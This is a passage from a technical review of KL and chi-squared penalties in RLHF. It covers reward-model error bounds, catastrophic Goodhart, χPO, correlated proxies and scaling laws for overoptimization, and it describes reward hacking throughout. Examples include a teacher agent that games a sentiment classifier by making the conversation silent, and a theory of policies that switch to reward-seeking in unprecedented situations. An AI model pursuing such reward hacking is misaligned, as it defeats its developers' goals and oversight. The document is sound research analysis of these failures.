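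The KL penalty can correspond to more than one set of reward perturbations. Brekelmans and colleagues explain that Derman and colleagues associate it with a set that limits each response's perturbation separately. In this notation, capping each perturbation at β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which depends on the policy, produces the same worst case. Any Δ below those caps also satisfies E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≤ 1, so this set lies inside the larger one that Brekelmans and colleagues describe. The larger set has the advantage of not changing with the policy.

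### A guarantee for any error

The inequality in the proof did not require Δ to lie in the perturbation set. Let Δ now be the actual reward-model error. Since r\* = r̂ − Δ, every policy satisfies

E_π[r\*] ≥ E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − β log E_ref[exp(Δ/β)].

The first two terms on the right are the penalised objective. The third is a correction that depends on the error, the reference policy and β, but not on the trained policy. If the error lies in the perturbation set, the correction never lowers the bound, so the true reward is at least as high as the penalised objective. Brekelmans and colleagues state the guarantee in this form, for rewards within the set. For other errors, the guarantee is lower by the size of the correction, and there is no guarantee if the exponential average is infinite.

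The best argument for treating the penalty as a hedge is that the developer can maximise the lower bound on true reward without knowing Δ. The correction is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximises the penalised objective also maximises the bound. The developer needs Δ only to calculate how much true reward the bound guarantees.

In the example, the error is 0 for A and B and 6 for C. The correction at β = 1 is log(0.99 + 0.01·e⁶) = 1.614. Other values of β give the following results, apart from differences of 0.001 due to rounding:

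| β | Largest permitted cut to C | Penalised objective | Correction | Lower bound on true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.21 | 0.403 | 0.349 | 0.053 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 0.524 | 1.614 | −1.090 | 0.110 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 0.964 | 3.698 | −2.734 | −1.448 |

A larger β lets the adversary change the reward more, which lowers the penalised objective. The objective therefore guarantees a lower reward, but against more errors. The correction for this particular error also shrinks, and faster than the penalised objective, so the lower bound rises.

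The bound is far from the actual reward at β = 1. By the identity in the proof, the gap is β KL(π‖q), where q is the reference policy reweighted by the error, in proportion to exp(Δ/β). The gap would be zero only if the trained policy π equalled q, which would require the true quality of responses to have had no effect on training. Here C has probability 0.80 under q but 0.119 under π.

Part of the gap also comes from using the training coefficient in the bound, although the inequality holds for any positive number in place of β. For the policy trained at β = 1, using 2 in the inequality gives a lower bound of 0.823 − 2·0.299 − 0.349 = −0.124, which is much closer to the actual value of 0.110. Such bounds may not help a developer choose β, because the correction depends on an error that nobody observes.

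The inequality also shows that the perturbation set contains exactly the errors for which the penalised objective is a lower bound on true reward for every policy. The bound holds for every error in the set, as shown above. For an error outside the set, the bound fails at the policy q. Equality holds there and the correction is positive, so q's true reward is lower than its penalised objective. A particular trained policy may still be safe from such an error if it does not favour the overrated responses.

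### Does the set resemble real errors?

Some equivalence between a regularised problem and a robust one is easy to obtain. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that, for any collection of rewards, there is a single reward for which training with an entropy bonus yields a policy that is robust over the whole collection. The proof sets this reward to log π\*, where π\* is the robust policy, so finding the reward requires solving the robust problem first. Ortega and Lee similarly remark that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximises. The KL result is more informative because it gives one explicit set of reward changes that applies to every policy and every proxy reward. Its value as protection depends on whether that set contains the errors that reward models make.

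The reference policy determines the shape of the perturbation set and β determines its size. The reward model is not part of the definition. Two developers with the same reference policy and β therefore have the same set, even if one trained a reward model on a million careful comparisons and the other assigns scores at random. Halving the reward model's errors does not change the set unless the developer also changes β. In the usual robust approach, described by Derman and colleagues, the set reflects confidence in an estimated model, whereas with a KL penalty it follows from the penalty the developer chooses.

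The set also excludes a large class of errors at every β. By Jensen's inequality, the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

E_ref[exp(Δ/β)] ≥ exp(E_ref[Δ]/β).

If the reward model overrates the reference policy's responses on average, the right side exceeds one and the error lies outside the set. In the example, the average error is 0.01·6 = 0.06, which is positive, so the error is outside the set for every β. An error that averages zero is also outside unless it is zero for every response the reference policy can produce. The set includes an error that overrates some responses only if it underrates others enough. At β = 2, for instance, an overrating of C by 6 would be inside the set if the reward model also underrated A and B by about 0.43 each.

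Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, so the developer could subtract 1.614 from every error in the example. This would place the example on the boundary of the set at β = 1, so that it is no longer excluded, and would leave the optimal policy unchanged. But it would also change the level of true reward that the guarantee refers to by the same amount, so the developer would gain nothing.

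Measuring improvement over the reference policy removes the dependence on the zero level, but the result is less favourable to the penalty. The relevant error is now Δ minus its average under the reference policy. Because this centred error averages zero, Jensen's inequality excludes it from the set unless Δ is the same for every response. So whenever Δ varies between responses, some policy's true improvement is smaller than its proxy improvement minus the penalty. Such policies exist even very close to the reference policy, because for a small move toward overrated responses, the loss from the error is proportional to the size of the move, while the KL divergence is proportional to its square. In the example at β = 2, the penalised objective rises by 0.083 above its value at the reference policy, but the true reward rises by only 0.021.

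The set expands as β grows, approaching the condition that the average error under the reference policy is negative, and contracts as β shrinks, approaching the condition that no response is overrated. Brekelmans and colleagues plot this change for two actions. With a strong penalty, the set's boundary is almost a straight line whose slope depends on the ratio of the reference probabilities, and with a weak penalty it approaches a right angle.

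A simpler assumption about errors leads to no useful penalty. Suppose the developer knows only that each score is wrong by at most ε, so the possible errors fill a box. In the worst case, every response's score drops by ε, so every policy's expected reward also drops by ε. In the terms used by Derman and colleagues, the support function of the box is constant over policies. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the robust choice is the greedy policy, which always produces the highest-scoring response (C in the example). With ε = 6, that policy has a guaranteed reward of 3 − 6 = −3, which equals its true reward, while always producing A guarantees only −6.

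Other sets of allowed errors give other penalties. If the sum of the squared errors over all responses is at most ε², the worst case lowers the policy's expected reward by ε times the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. That penalty encourages the policy to spread its probability over many responses, but it treats a fluent summary and a random string alike because it contains no reference policy. If each response has its own error limit, the penalty is the average limit under the policy, which is the same as lowering each score by its own margin of uncertainty. The KL form requires a set in which errors can be largest on responses the reference policy rarely produces.

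That shape is plausible for some reward models. If all responses of some type are overrated by the same amount and have total probability p under the reference policy, the set allows an overrating of at most β log(1/p). The limit is 0.69β for a type that makes up half of the policy's responses, 6.9β for one in a thousand and 13.8β for one in a million. Suppose labelers compare 10,000 pairs of responses from the reference policy. The first type appears about 10,000 times, the second about 20 times, and the third probably never. A reward model trained on those comparisons should have the smallest errors on the first type and the largest on the third, which is also how the limits are ordered.

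The defence is weaker when the compared responses come from sources other than the reference policy. Even when they all come from it, the allowed errors need not match the reward model's actual errors in size. As a type of response becomes rarer, the sampling error of its average grows in proportion to 1/√p, much faster than the limit on allowed errors, which grows as log(1/p). Going from half of all responses to one in a million multiplies the sampling error by about 700 and the limit by 20. More data does not reduce errors that labelers introduce, such as the preference for copied sentences that Ziegler and colleagues found. These errors can be large on common responses, where the set allows only small ones.

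### Robustness to a shifted distribution is different

Another robust problem uses a KL divergence and an exponential average, and it is easy to confuse with this one. In it, the adversary changes the probabilities of outcomes and pays for the change in KL divergence. Hahami and colleagues use it as the worst-case step that makes uncertainty lower a response's score. The adversary replaces p, the distribution over the response's possible rewards, with a distribution Q at a cost of β KL(Q‖p), and the lowest value it can achieve is

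min_Q { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) } = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

This pessimistic value differs from the effective reward in the Bayesian reading by two minus signs, one on the reward inside the exponential and one on the logarithm outside. It is never above the average reward. If C's reward is equally likely to be 3 or −3, the pessimistic value at β = 1 is −2.31, while the effective reward is +2.31.

The signs differ because the KL divergence restrains the policy, which is optimized to raise the reward, in the RLHF objective, but restrains the adversary, which tries to lower it, in the problem that Hahami and colleagues consider. In the three-response example with β = 1, the reference policy's average proxy reward is 0.320. A policy that can shift the distribution of responses to raise the reward, with a penalty of one point per nat, reaches 0.524. An adversary that can shift the same distribution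 under the same penalty brings the value down to 0.214. Ortega and Lee describe a single formula that covers both cases, with a positive coefficient for the policy and a negative one for the adversary.

The practical difference is in how uncertain scores are treated. If a reward model outputs only C's average reward of 0, a KL penalty with β = 1 gives C a probability of 0.007, whether the reward is certainly 0 or equally likely to be 3 or −3. Using the pessimistic value in the uncertain case lowers that probability to 0.0007. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy's penalty and the adversary's for simplicity, but note that the two coefficients have distinct roles and need not be equal.

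## Which reward errors a KL penalty can and cannot contain

A KL penalty limits how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy. This also limits the reward-model error in the trained policy's responses, but only if large errors are exponentially rare among the reference policy's responses. Training the reward model on comparisons gives a weaker assurance, that its average squared error is small. A reward model can meet that standard and still badly overrate a rare response, which the trained policy may then learn to produce most of the time.

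### What the limit needs and what training supplies

The inequality behind the adversarial interpretation holds for any positive number s in place of β. Every policy within d nats of the reference policy therefore satisfies

E_π[Δ] ≤ s·d + s log E_ref[exp(Δ/s)].

Minimising the right side over s gives the largest average error that a policy can reach within the limit. If the errors are normally distributed under the reference policy, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, this largest average error is σ√(2d). With σ = 0.5, a policy within 10 nats of the reference policy can have an average error of at most 2.2 points.

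Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to enough pairs sampled from the reference policy makes the mean squared error E_ref[Δ²] small, apart from a constant per prompt that comparisons cannot determine. A large error adds far less to this average than to an average of exponentiated errors.

Suppose the true reward is zero for every response to a prompt, and the reward model scores all of them correctly except one, which it overrates by 10 points. The reference policy produces that response once in a million samples. The root-mean-square error on reference samples is √(10⁻⁶·10²) = 0.01, so the reward model looks almost perfect. A dataset of 10,000 comparisons has a 2% chance of containing the response.

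Tilting the reference policy multiplies the response's weight by exp(10/β). At β = 1, the factor is about 22,000, and the trained policy produces the response 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 485 million, and the share is 99.8%. Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises the average of exp(Δ/β) under the reference policy from 1.02 to 486, while the mean squared error stays the same. A policy that always produced the response would be log 10⁶ = 13.8 nats from the reference policy. At β = 0.5, the KL penalty for that distance is 6.9 points, which is less than the response's reward of 10.

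The chi-squared divergence charges far more for the same move. It is

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(π/π_ref − 1)²] = E_π[π/π_ref] − 1,

which comes to 999,999 for the policy that always produces the response. If the developer replaced the KL penalty with 0.5·χ², the best policy would produce the response about 11 times in a million.

This divergence suits a mean squared error. An average under the trained policy equals an average under the reference policy in which each response has weight π/π_ref. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, applied to the product of weight and error, gives

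|E_π[Δ]| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)) · √(E_ref[Δ²]).

For the policy that always produces the overrated response, the right side is 1,000 × 0.01 = 10, which equals the policy's average error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) states the bound for reward models trained on responses from a mixture of policies, and measures the divergence from that mixture. It also separates mismatch in prompts from mismatch in responses. A KL penalty compares two policies' responses to the same prompt, so it offers no protection when users send prompts unlike those the labelers saw.

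A policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and the reward model's root-mean-square error under the reference policy do not together bound the policy's average reward error. Suppose the reward model overrates one response by 10,000 points and scores all others correctly, and the reference policy produces that response with probability one in a trillion. The root-mean-square error under the reference policy is then 0.01 points. A policy that produces the response 4.25% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference policy's relative probabilities, stays within one nat of the reference policy but has an average error of 425 points.

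Real reward models do not produce scores of that size, and bounded scores limit how far the optimal policy can move from the reference policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, note that if rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal policy changes no response's probability by more than a factor of exp(R/β). With R = 10 and β = 0.5, however, this factor is about 485 million, the same as in the example.

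Common implementations can further weaken the penalty on rare responses. Tang and colleagues note that developers often clip each sampled log-ratio to a range from −τ to τ, because a few extreme values can destabilise training. With τ = 5 and β = 0.5, the penalty for the one-in-a-million response would be 2.5 points instead of 6.9. A higher threshold reduces this distortion but makes the estimated penalty noisier.

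### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than every exponential function e^(−at). The average of exp(Δ/s) is then infinite for every s, and the cap on error disappears. The table gives the largest average error that a policy can reach when the errors have mean zero and standard deviation 0.5 under the reference policy:

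| Distribution of errors | Within 1 nat | Within 10 nats | Within 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Exponential | 1.1 | 6.3 | 11.6 |
| Power law (heavy-tailed) | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Kwa and colleagues prove the last row in their first theorem. From any heavy-tailed distribution, they construct another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. They do this by raising the probability of exceeding a high threshold t to c/t. Each outcome above the threshold exceeds t, so the mean rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. Under a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero as t rises, whereas under an exponential tail log(1/p) grows in proportion to t and the divergence does not shrink.

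For example, suppose the reward model's error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, and the trained policy raises that probability to 10/t. At t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. This raises the average error by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same 15-point increase requires a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

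Their second theorem shows that when the original distribution has light tails, a bounded KL divergence implies a bounded mean, and the mean returns to its original value as the divergence goes to zero. The proof uses the fact that reweighting outcomes exponentially, as the tilted reference policy does, reaches a given mean with the smallest KL divergence.

The third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A response's reward depends only on the finished text, and adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. A policy can therefore multiply each response's probability under the reference policy by a factor that depends only on the response's reward. The KL divergence between the two policies then equals the divergence between their reward distributions, so the first theorem applies.

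If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies very close to the reference policy have an enormous proxy reward and almost no gain in true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Such policies provably exist, though training might not find them. The penalised objective does not discourage them, since the partition function Z is infinite and the objective has no maximum at any β.

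The fourth theorem is favourable to the penalty. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and are independent under the reference policy, and the true reward has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The closed form shows why independence helps. The weight exp(r̂/β) factors into exp(r\*/β)·exp(Δ/β), and if the error is independent of quality, the second factor favours good and bad responses equally. As long as the averages are finite, the policy achieves the same true reward at a given β as it would with a perfect reward model, and the error only adds to the divergence.

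Independence fails in the three-response example, where C is both the worst response and the most overrated. Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice too, and they show that it is not enough to assume instead that the error averages zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample, the error varies only among responses of middling quality, so selecting for a very high proxy reward picks out middling responses with large errors, and the true reward stays bounded however strict the selection. They also replace the KL penalty with a cutoff that keeps only responses above a given score. Under slightly stronger assumptions, heavy and light tails lead to the same two outcomes, so the problem is not specific to KL divergence.

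To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined how scores were distributed for two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked approximately normal for Pythia on random strings and for Starling on the generated texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous.

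Because random samples rarely reach the extremes, the researchers also searched for high-scoring strings with an optimisation method designed to find adversarial prompts. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the language model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. An attack of this kind requires far too much KL divergence to produce catastrophic Goodhart.

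These tests offer some reassurance that the reward error isn't extremely heavy-tailed, but they can easily miss rarer individual failures. A sample of 16,000 texts has a 1.6% chance of containing the one-in-a-million response. Light tails also don't guarantee protection. The error in that example is light-tailed because it never exceeds 10 points, yet at β = 0.5 the policy still gives the response most of its probability. For the penalty to contain the error at the β used in training, the average of exp(Δ/β) must be modest as well as finite.

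Light-tailed, independent errors should not cause overoptimization, yet earlier controlled experiments had found it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, perhaps because optimization activates features that the reward model scores highly but people dislike. For this reason, and because of the heavy-tailed case, they conclude that the KL term alone cannot account for RLHF's success. A bounded reward would rule out the heavy-tailed case, but it can distort the goal. For example, a stock-trading agent should treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one, but a bounded reward may score the two almost the same.

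### Coverage and the amount of data

Chi-squared divergence also determines how many comparisons a developer needs. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues use the coverage coefficient

C(π) = E_π[π/π_ref] = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy puts more probability on responses the reference policy rarely produces. In the three-response example, it is 2.4 for the optimal policy at β = 1 and 100 for a policy that always produces C. When the coefficient is high, samples from the reference policy contain little information about how good the other policy is.

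Suppose the developer wants to do nearly as well as some policy π′. Under a single-policy guarantee, the number of comparisons required grows with C(π′), so the developer can match any policy that the data cover well, and the result is never much worse than the reference policy. Under an all-policy guarantee, the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy the network could represent. For a language model, that coefficient may be extremely large, because some of these policies put most of their probability on texts the reference policy almost never produces. Even maximising the proxy reward with no penalty achieves an all-policy guarantee. Huang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that PPO and DPO do no better in a simplified setting with linear policies.

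Adding a chi-squared penalty gives the stronger guarantee because the penalty grows faster than the error it has to offset. Let ε be the root-mean-square error on reference samples. By the Cauchy-Schwarz bound, the trained policy's proxy reward overstates its true reward by at most ε√(1 + χ²). Subtracting a penalty of βχ² leaves at most

ε√(1 + χ²) − βχ² ≤ ε + ε²/(4β),

whatever the policy. The right side does not contain the policy's coverage coefficient, which is why policies that the data cover badly no longer matter. In the one-in-a-million example with β = 0.5, the right side is about 0.01. With a KL penalty of the same size, the optimal policy's proxy reward still overstates its true reward by 3.1 points after subtracting the penalty.

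The cost of the penalty is bias against good policies that differ from the reference policy. Apart from constants, the shortfall relative to π′ is at most

ε√C(π′) + β·C(π′) + ε²/β.

Raising β increases the second term and lowers the third. The best β is proportional to ε/√C(π′), so it should fall in proportion to 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. Huang and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how to choose the ideal β from data, because it depends on coverage coefficients and true rewards that the developer cannot observe.

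The guarantee's constants grow exponentially with the range of the true reward, because under the Bradley-Terry model a response with a large lead wins almost every comparison, whether the lead is 8 points or 10. The guarantee also assumes that people's choices follow from some underlying score. Without that assumption, a labeler could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can then achieve a single-policy guarantee.

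KL regularisation does have its own coverage benefit when labeling continues during training. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that a policy with a nearly optimal penalised true reward also covers the optimal policy reasonably well. Collecting labels from the best policy so far therefore helps find a better one, which is not generally true without the penalty. The constant in their bound is about 9 when R = 1 and β = 1, but it grows roughly as exp(2R/β), so the guarantee is weak when the penalty is small relative to the rewards.

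### χPO: a one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared penalty into a practical method by repeating the derivation of DPO. Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). DPO's implicit reward is β log z. Their method, χ²-Preference Optimization or χPO, replaces it with

β(z + log z).

The rest of the loss is the same, except that χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to a fixed range. The new term z comes from the chi-squared penalty, which the paper defines with a factor of one half. The logarithm comes from a KL penalty, which χPO keeps because a chi-squared penalty alone can push a response's probability to zero, and the response's reward can then no longer be recovered from the policy.

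When the ratio z is moderate or large, z outweighs log z, so a high score shifts probability much less than it would under KL alone. Suppose one response scores 10 points above another at β = 0.5, and the lower-scoring response keeps its reference probability. To represent this lead, DPO has to multiply the higher-scoring response's probability by 485 million, whereas χPO multiplies it by about 18. In general, the optimal ratio is at most of order 1 + R/β under the mixed penalty, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone.

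Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and χPO with four responses and n comparisons. A safe response has a true reward of 0.5 and reference probability 1/2. Two rare responses have reference probability 1/(2n) each, and one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response has a true reward of 0 and the remaining probability. In about 14% of datasets neither rare response appears, and the fitted reward model may then give its highest rating to the rare response whose true reward is 0. When this happens with n = 1,000 and β = 0.072, DPO puts half its probability on that response, and its average true reward is 0.25. With the same β and reward model, χPO puts less than 0.4% on it and averages 0.49.

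A larger β would prevent DPO from failing in this case. At β = 0.145, its average true reward is 0.47. Huang and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate construction in an appendix to show that DPO can fail at every β.

They also trained both methods to summarize Reddit posts, starting from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the results with a baseline and chose the trained model's summary at these rates:

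| β | Epochs of training | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the standard setting, with β = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. Part of that advantage reflects a stronger penalty at the same β, since χPO adds a chi-squared term to the KL term and its policies stayed closer to the reference model. The experiment, which covers one small model on one task, supports the claim that χPO tolerates a badly chosen β, but it is weaker evidence that χPO beats a well-tuned DPO.

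### Correlated proxies

A developer who has some measurements of true quality can use the proxy's observed accuracy to set a chi-squared penalty. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a usable proxy as one whose correlation r with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behaviour. Such a proxy can still have enormous errors on behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

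Let G\* and Ĝ be a policy's gains in true and proxy reward over the reference policy, and σ\* and σ̂ the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

G\*/σ\* ≥ (1/r)·[ Ĝ/σ̂ − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ].

The proxy can be split into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then limits how much of the proxy gain can come from the remainder, which gives a lower bound on the true reward gain. Maximising this bound is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̂√(1 − r²). A better proxy therefore needs a weaker penalty, whereas the KL penalty's perturbation set does not link penalty strength to proxy quality.

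In the three-response example, r is 0.40 and λ is 0.48. The best policy under this objective never produces A, produces B 90% of the time and C 10%, and has a mean true reward of 0.60, compared with 0.286 for the best KL-penalised policy, at β near 2.7. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.19 over the reference policy's 0.26, and the actual gain is 0.34. However, the developer would need to know r, which requires measuring true reward on some reference samples. An estimate from a small sample would miss rare errors, such as the overrating of C.

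Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to measure divergence between occupancy measures, the distributions of states and actions that two policies visit over time. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step barely changes the action probabilities but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. With the best coefficient, a KL penalty on actions gave a median true reward of −73,400 in this simulation, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on occupancy reached −47,600. The two kinds of divergence are equivalent when a chatbot writes a single response to a prompt, but they differ when a model uses tools or holds a conversation over several turns.

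They also tested both divergences in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with the chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with the KL penalty, compared with 16.37 for the reference policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. The gap between the penalties is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. In this test, having a penalty mattered far more than which divergence it used, although the chi-squared runs varied less and worked over a wider range of coefficients. The comparison also favors both penalties, because the researchers chose the best coefficient using the true reward.

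*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition, combining it with robust optimisation.

### When the reference policy is only an imitation

The chi-squared results address errors in the reward but still assume that the reference policy is trustworthy. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question that assumption in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. The reference policy is a language model trained to imitate human writers, and it is the writers whom the developer trusts. The penalty keeps the trained policy close to the imitation, but that may not keep it close to what the writers would do.

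Suppose a demonstrator never takes a certain harmful action, but an imitator trained on finite data gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is 0.005 nats, so the imitation looks excellent. Training a predictive model keeps only this divergence small, which hardly penalises the imitator for adding behaviour the demonstrator would never show. If a trained policy copies the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite. A chi-squared penalty would not help here, because the trained policy and its reference are identical.

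The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns situations that have never occurred. They model the reference policy as an ideal Bayesian predictor that averages over every computable model of the demonstrator. Each model's prior weight halves with every additional bit in its program. Every model has a modified version that behaves identically until some unprecedented event and then maximises reward. Past data cannot distinguish the two, so if the modification takes L extra bits, the modified version keeps at least 2^(−L) of the original's weight.

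A fine-tuned policy can therefore switch to near-optimal reward seeking once the event occurs, and this adds about L bits of divergence, however well the demonstrator would have behaved. L is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

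The researchers looked for the same pattern in a real language model, using Mixtral 8x7B as the reference policy. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned more reward when a sentiment classifier scored the student's replies as more positive. A constant KL penalty was hard to tune. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never improved. The one-in-a-million example has a similarly sharp transition between β = 1 and β = 0.5. Instead of a constant penalty, the researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

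With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence. Continuing it added little KL divergence because the reference model assigns high probability to continuing a repeated pattern. The agent also switched to single spacing, which fit more empty exchanges into the conversation. With 10 nats, it achieved this silence only part of the time. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose the untrained model over the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of cases and over the 10-nat agents in 84.7%.

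Empty messages were no less frequent when the conversation was longer but the KL budget stayed the same. The divergence per token fell because starting the pattern added divergence only once. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the divergence of the whole episode, since an early change may affect everything after it even when the average per token is low.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the reference model gave silence too high a probability. A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore an anxious student even that often in real conversations. This is a guess about the training data, which they did not inspect. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested. The theorem relies on near-optimal behaviour being simple to describe because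 it is near-optimal, but silence is simple for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and say that current systems are too weak to show the full failure.

Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. If the true demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. Any limit on divergence from the imitator then also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. An ensemble of models might approximate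 it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is strong reason to think it includes all the relevant possibilities.

A commenter in the forum thread on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggested instead applying the penalty at several scales. A teacher who says nothing may look unremarkable token by token, but a summary of the conversation would look strange. The commenter noted that this needs testing, since the model might not assign a low probability to a strange summary.

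There is also a dispute about how well a penalty based on imitation works in new situations. A developer who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation may be equally able to extrapolate what normal behaviour would be there, in which case the penalty is no more limited than the reward. The counterargument is that people can often judge an outcome confidently when they could not have produced the steps that led to it, as with a won game of chess or a cure for malaria. Cohen and colleagues concede that any penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could also keep a system from using abilities that people lack.

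## What experiments show about the penalty

The KL penalty keeps a policy near the reference policy, but so does training for fewer steps. If the penalty does nothing else, a developer could drop it and stop training sooner. To be more useful than early stopping, the penalty should lead to a higher true reward than the peak of an unpenalised run. The first controlled study found no such gain, but some later experiments found one, mostly where the reward was easy to exploit.

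### A reward model in place of people

Tracking true reward throughout training would take a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a "gold" reward model instead of human judges, a six-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. They made 100,000 comparisons by sampling pairs of responses and marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

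They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the reference policy's gold score to zero. The gold score R then followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

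reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d),

where a and b are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = a/(2b) and the reinforcement learning peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). Under best-of-n, the whole gain is gone at four times the divergence of the peak. Under reinforcement learning, it is gone at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence of the peak.

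Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted better than the alternatives, but they note that it probably fails near the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

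Later researchers used the same design to test reward-model ensembles, and the curve also fits results outside its original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to DPO and similar methods, replacing the gold score with win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, so training without a separate reward model produces much the same rise and fall.

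### The penalty and early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied β in only one group of runs, with the policy and the proxy reward model at 1.2 billion parameters each, and set it to zero in all the others. A penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but at any given divergence that score was the same with or without it. They concluded that the penalty acted like early stopping. However, the penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores.

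The higher proxy reward is expected, since no policy at the same divergence has a higher proxy reward than the tilted reference policy. Penalised training moves toward that policy, while an unpenalised run also makes changes that increase divergence without increasing reward. As far as the researchers could measure, all the extra proxy reward in these runs was reward-model error.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its result on the KL penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO, the algorithm used in its experiments, also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This indirectly slows the drift from the reference policy and, for reasons the researchers did not know, seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

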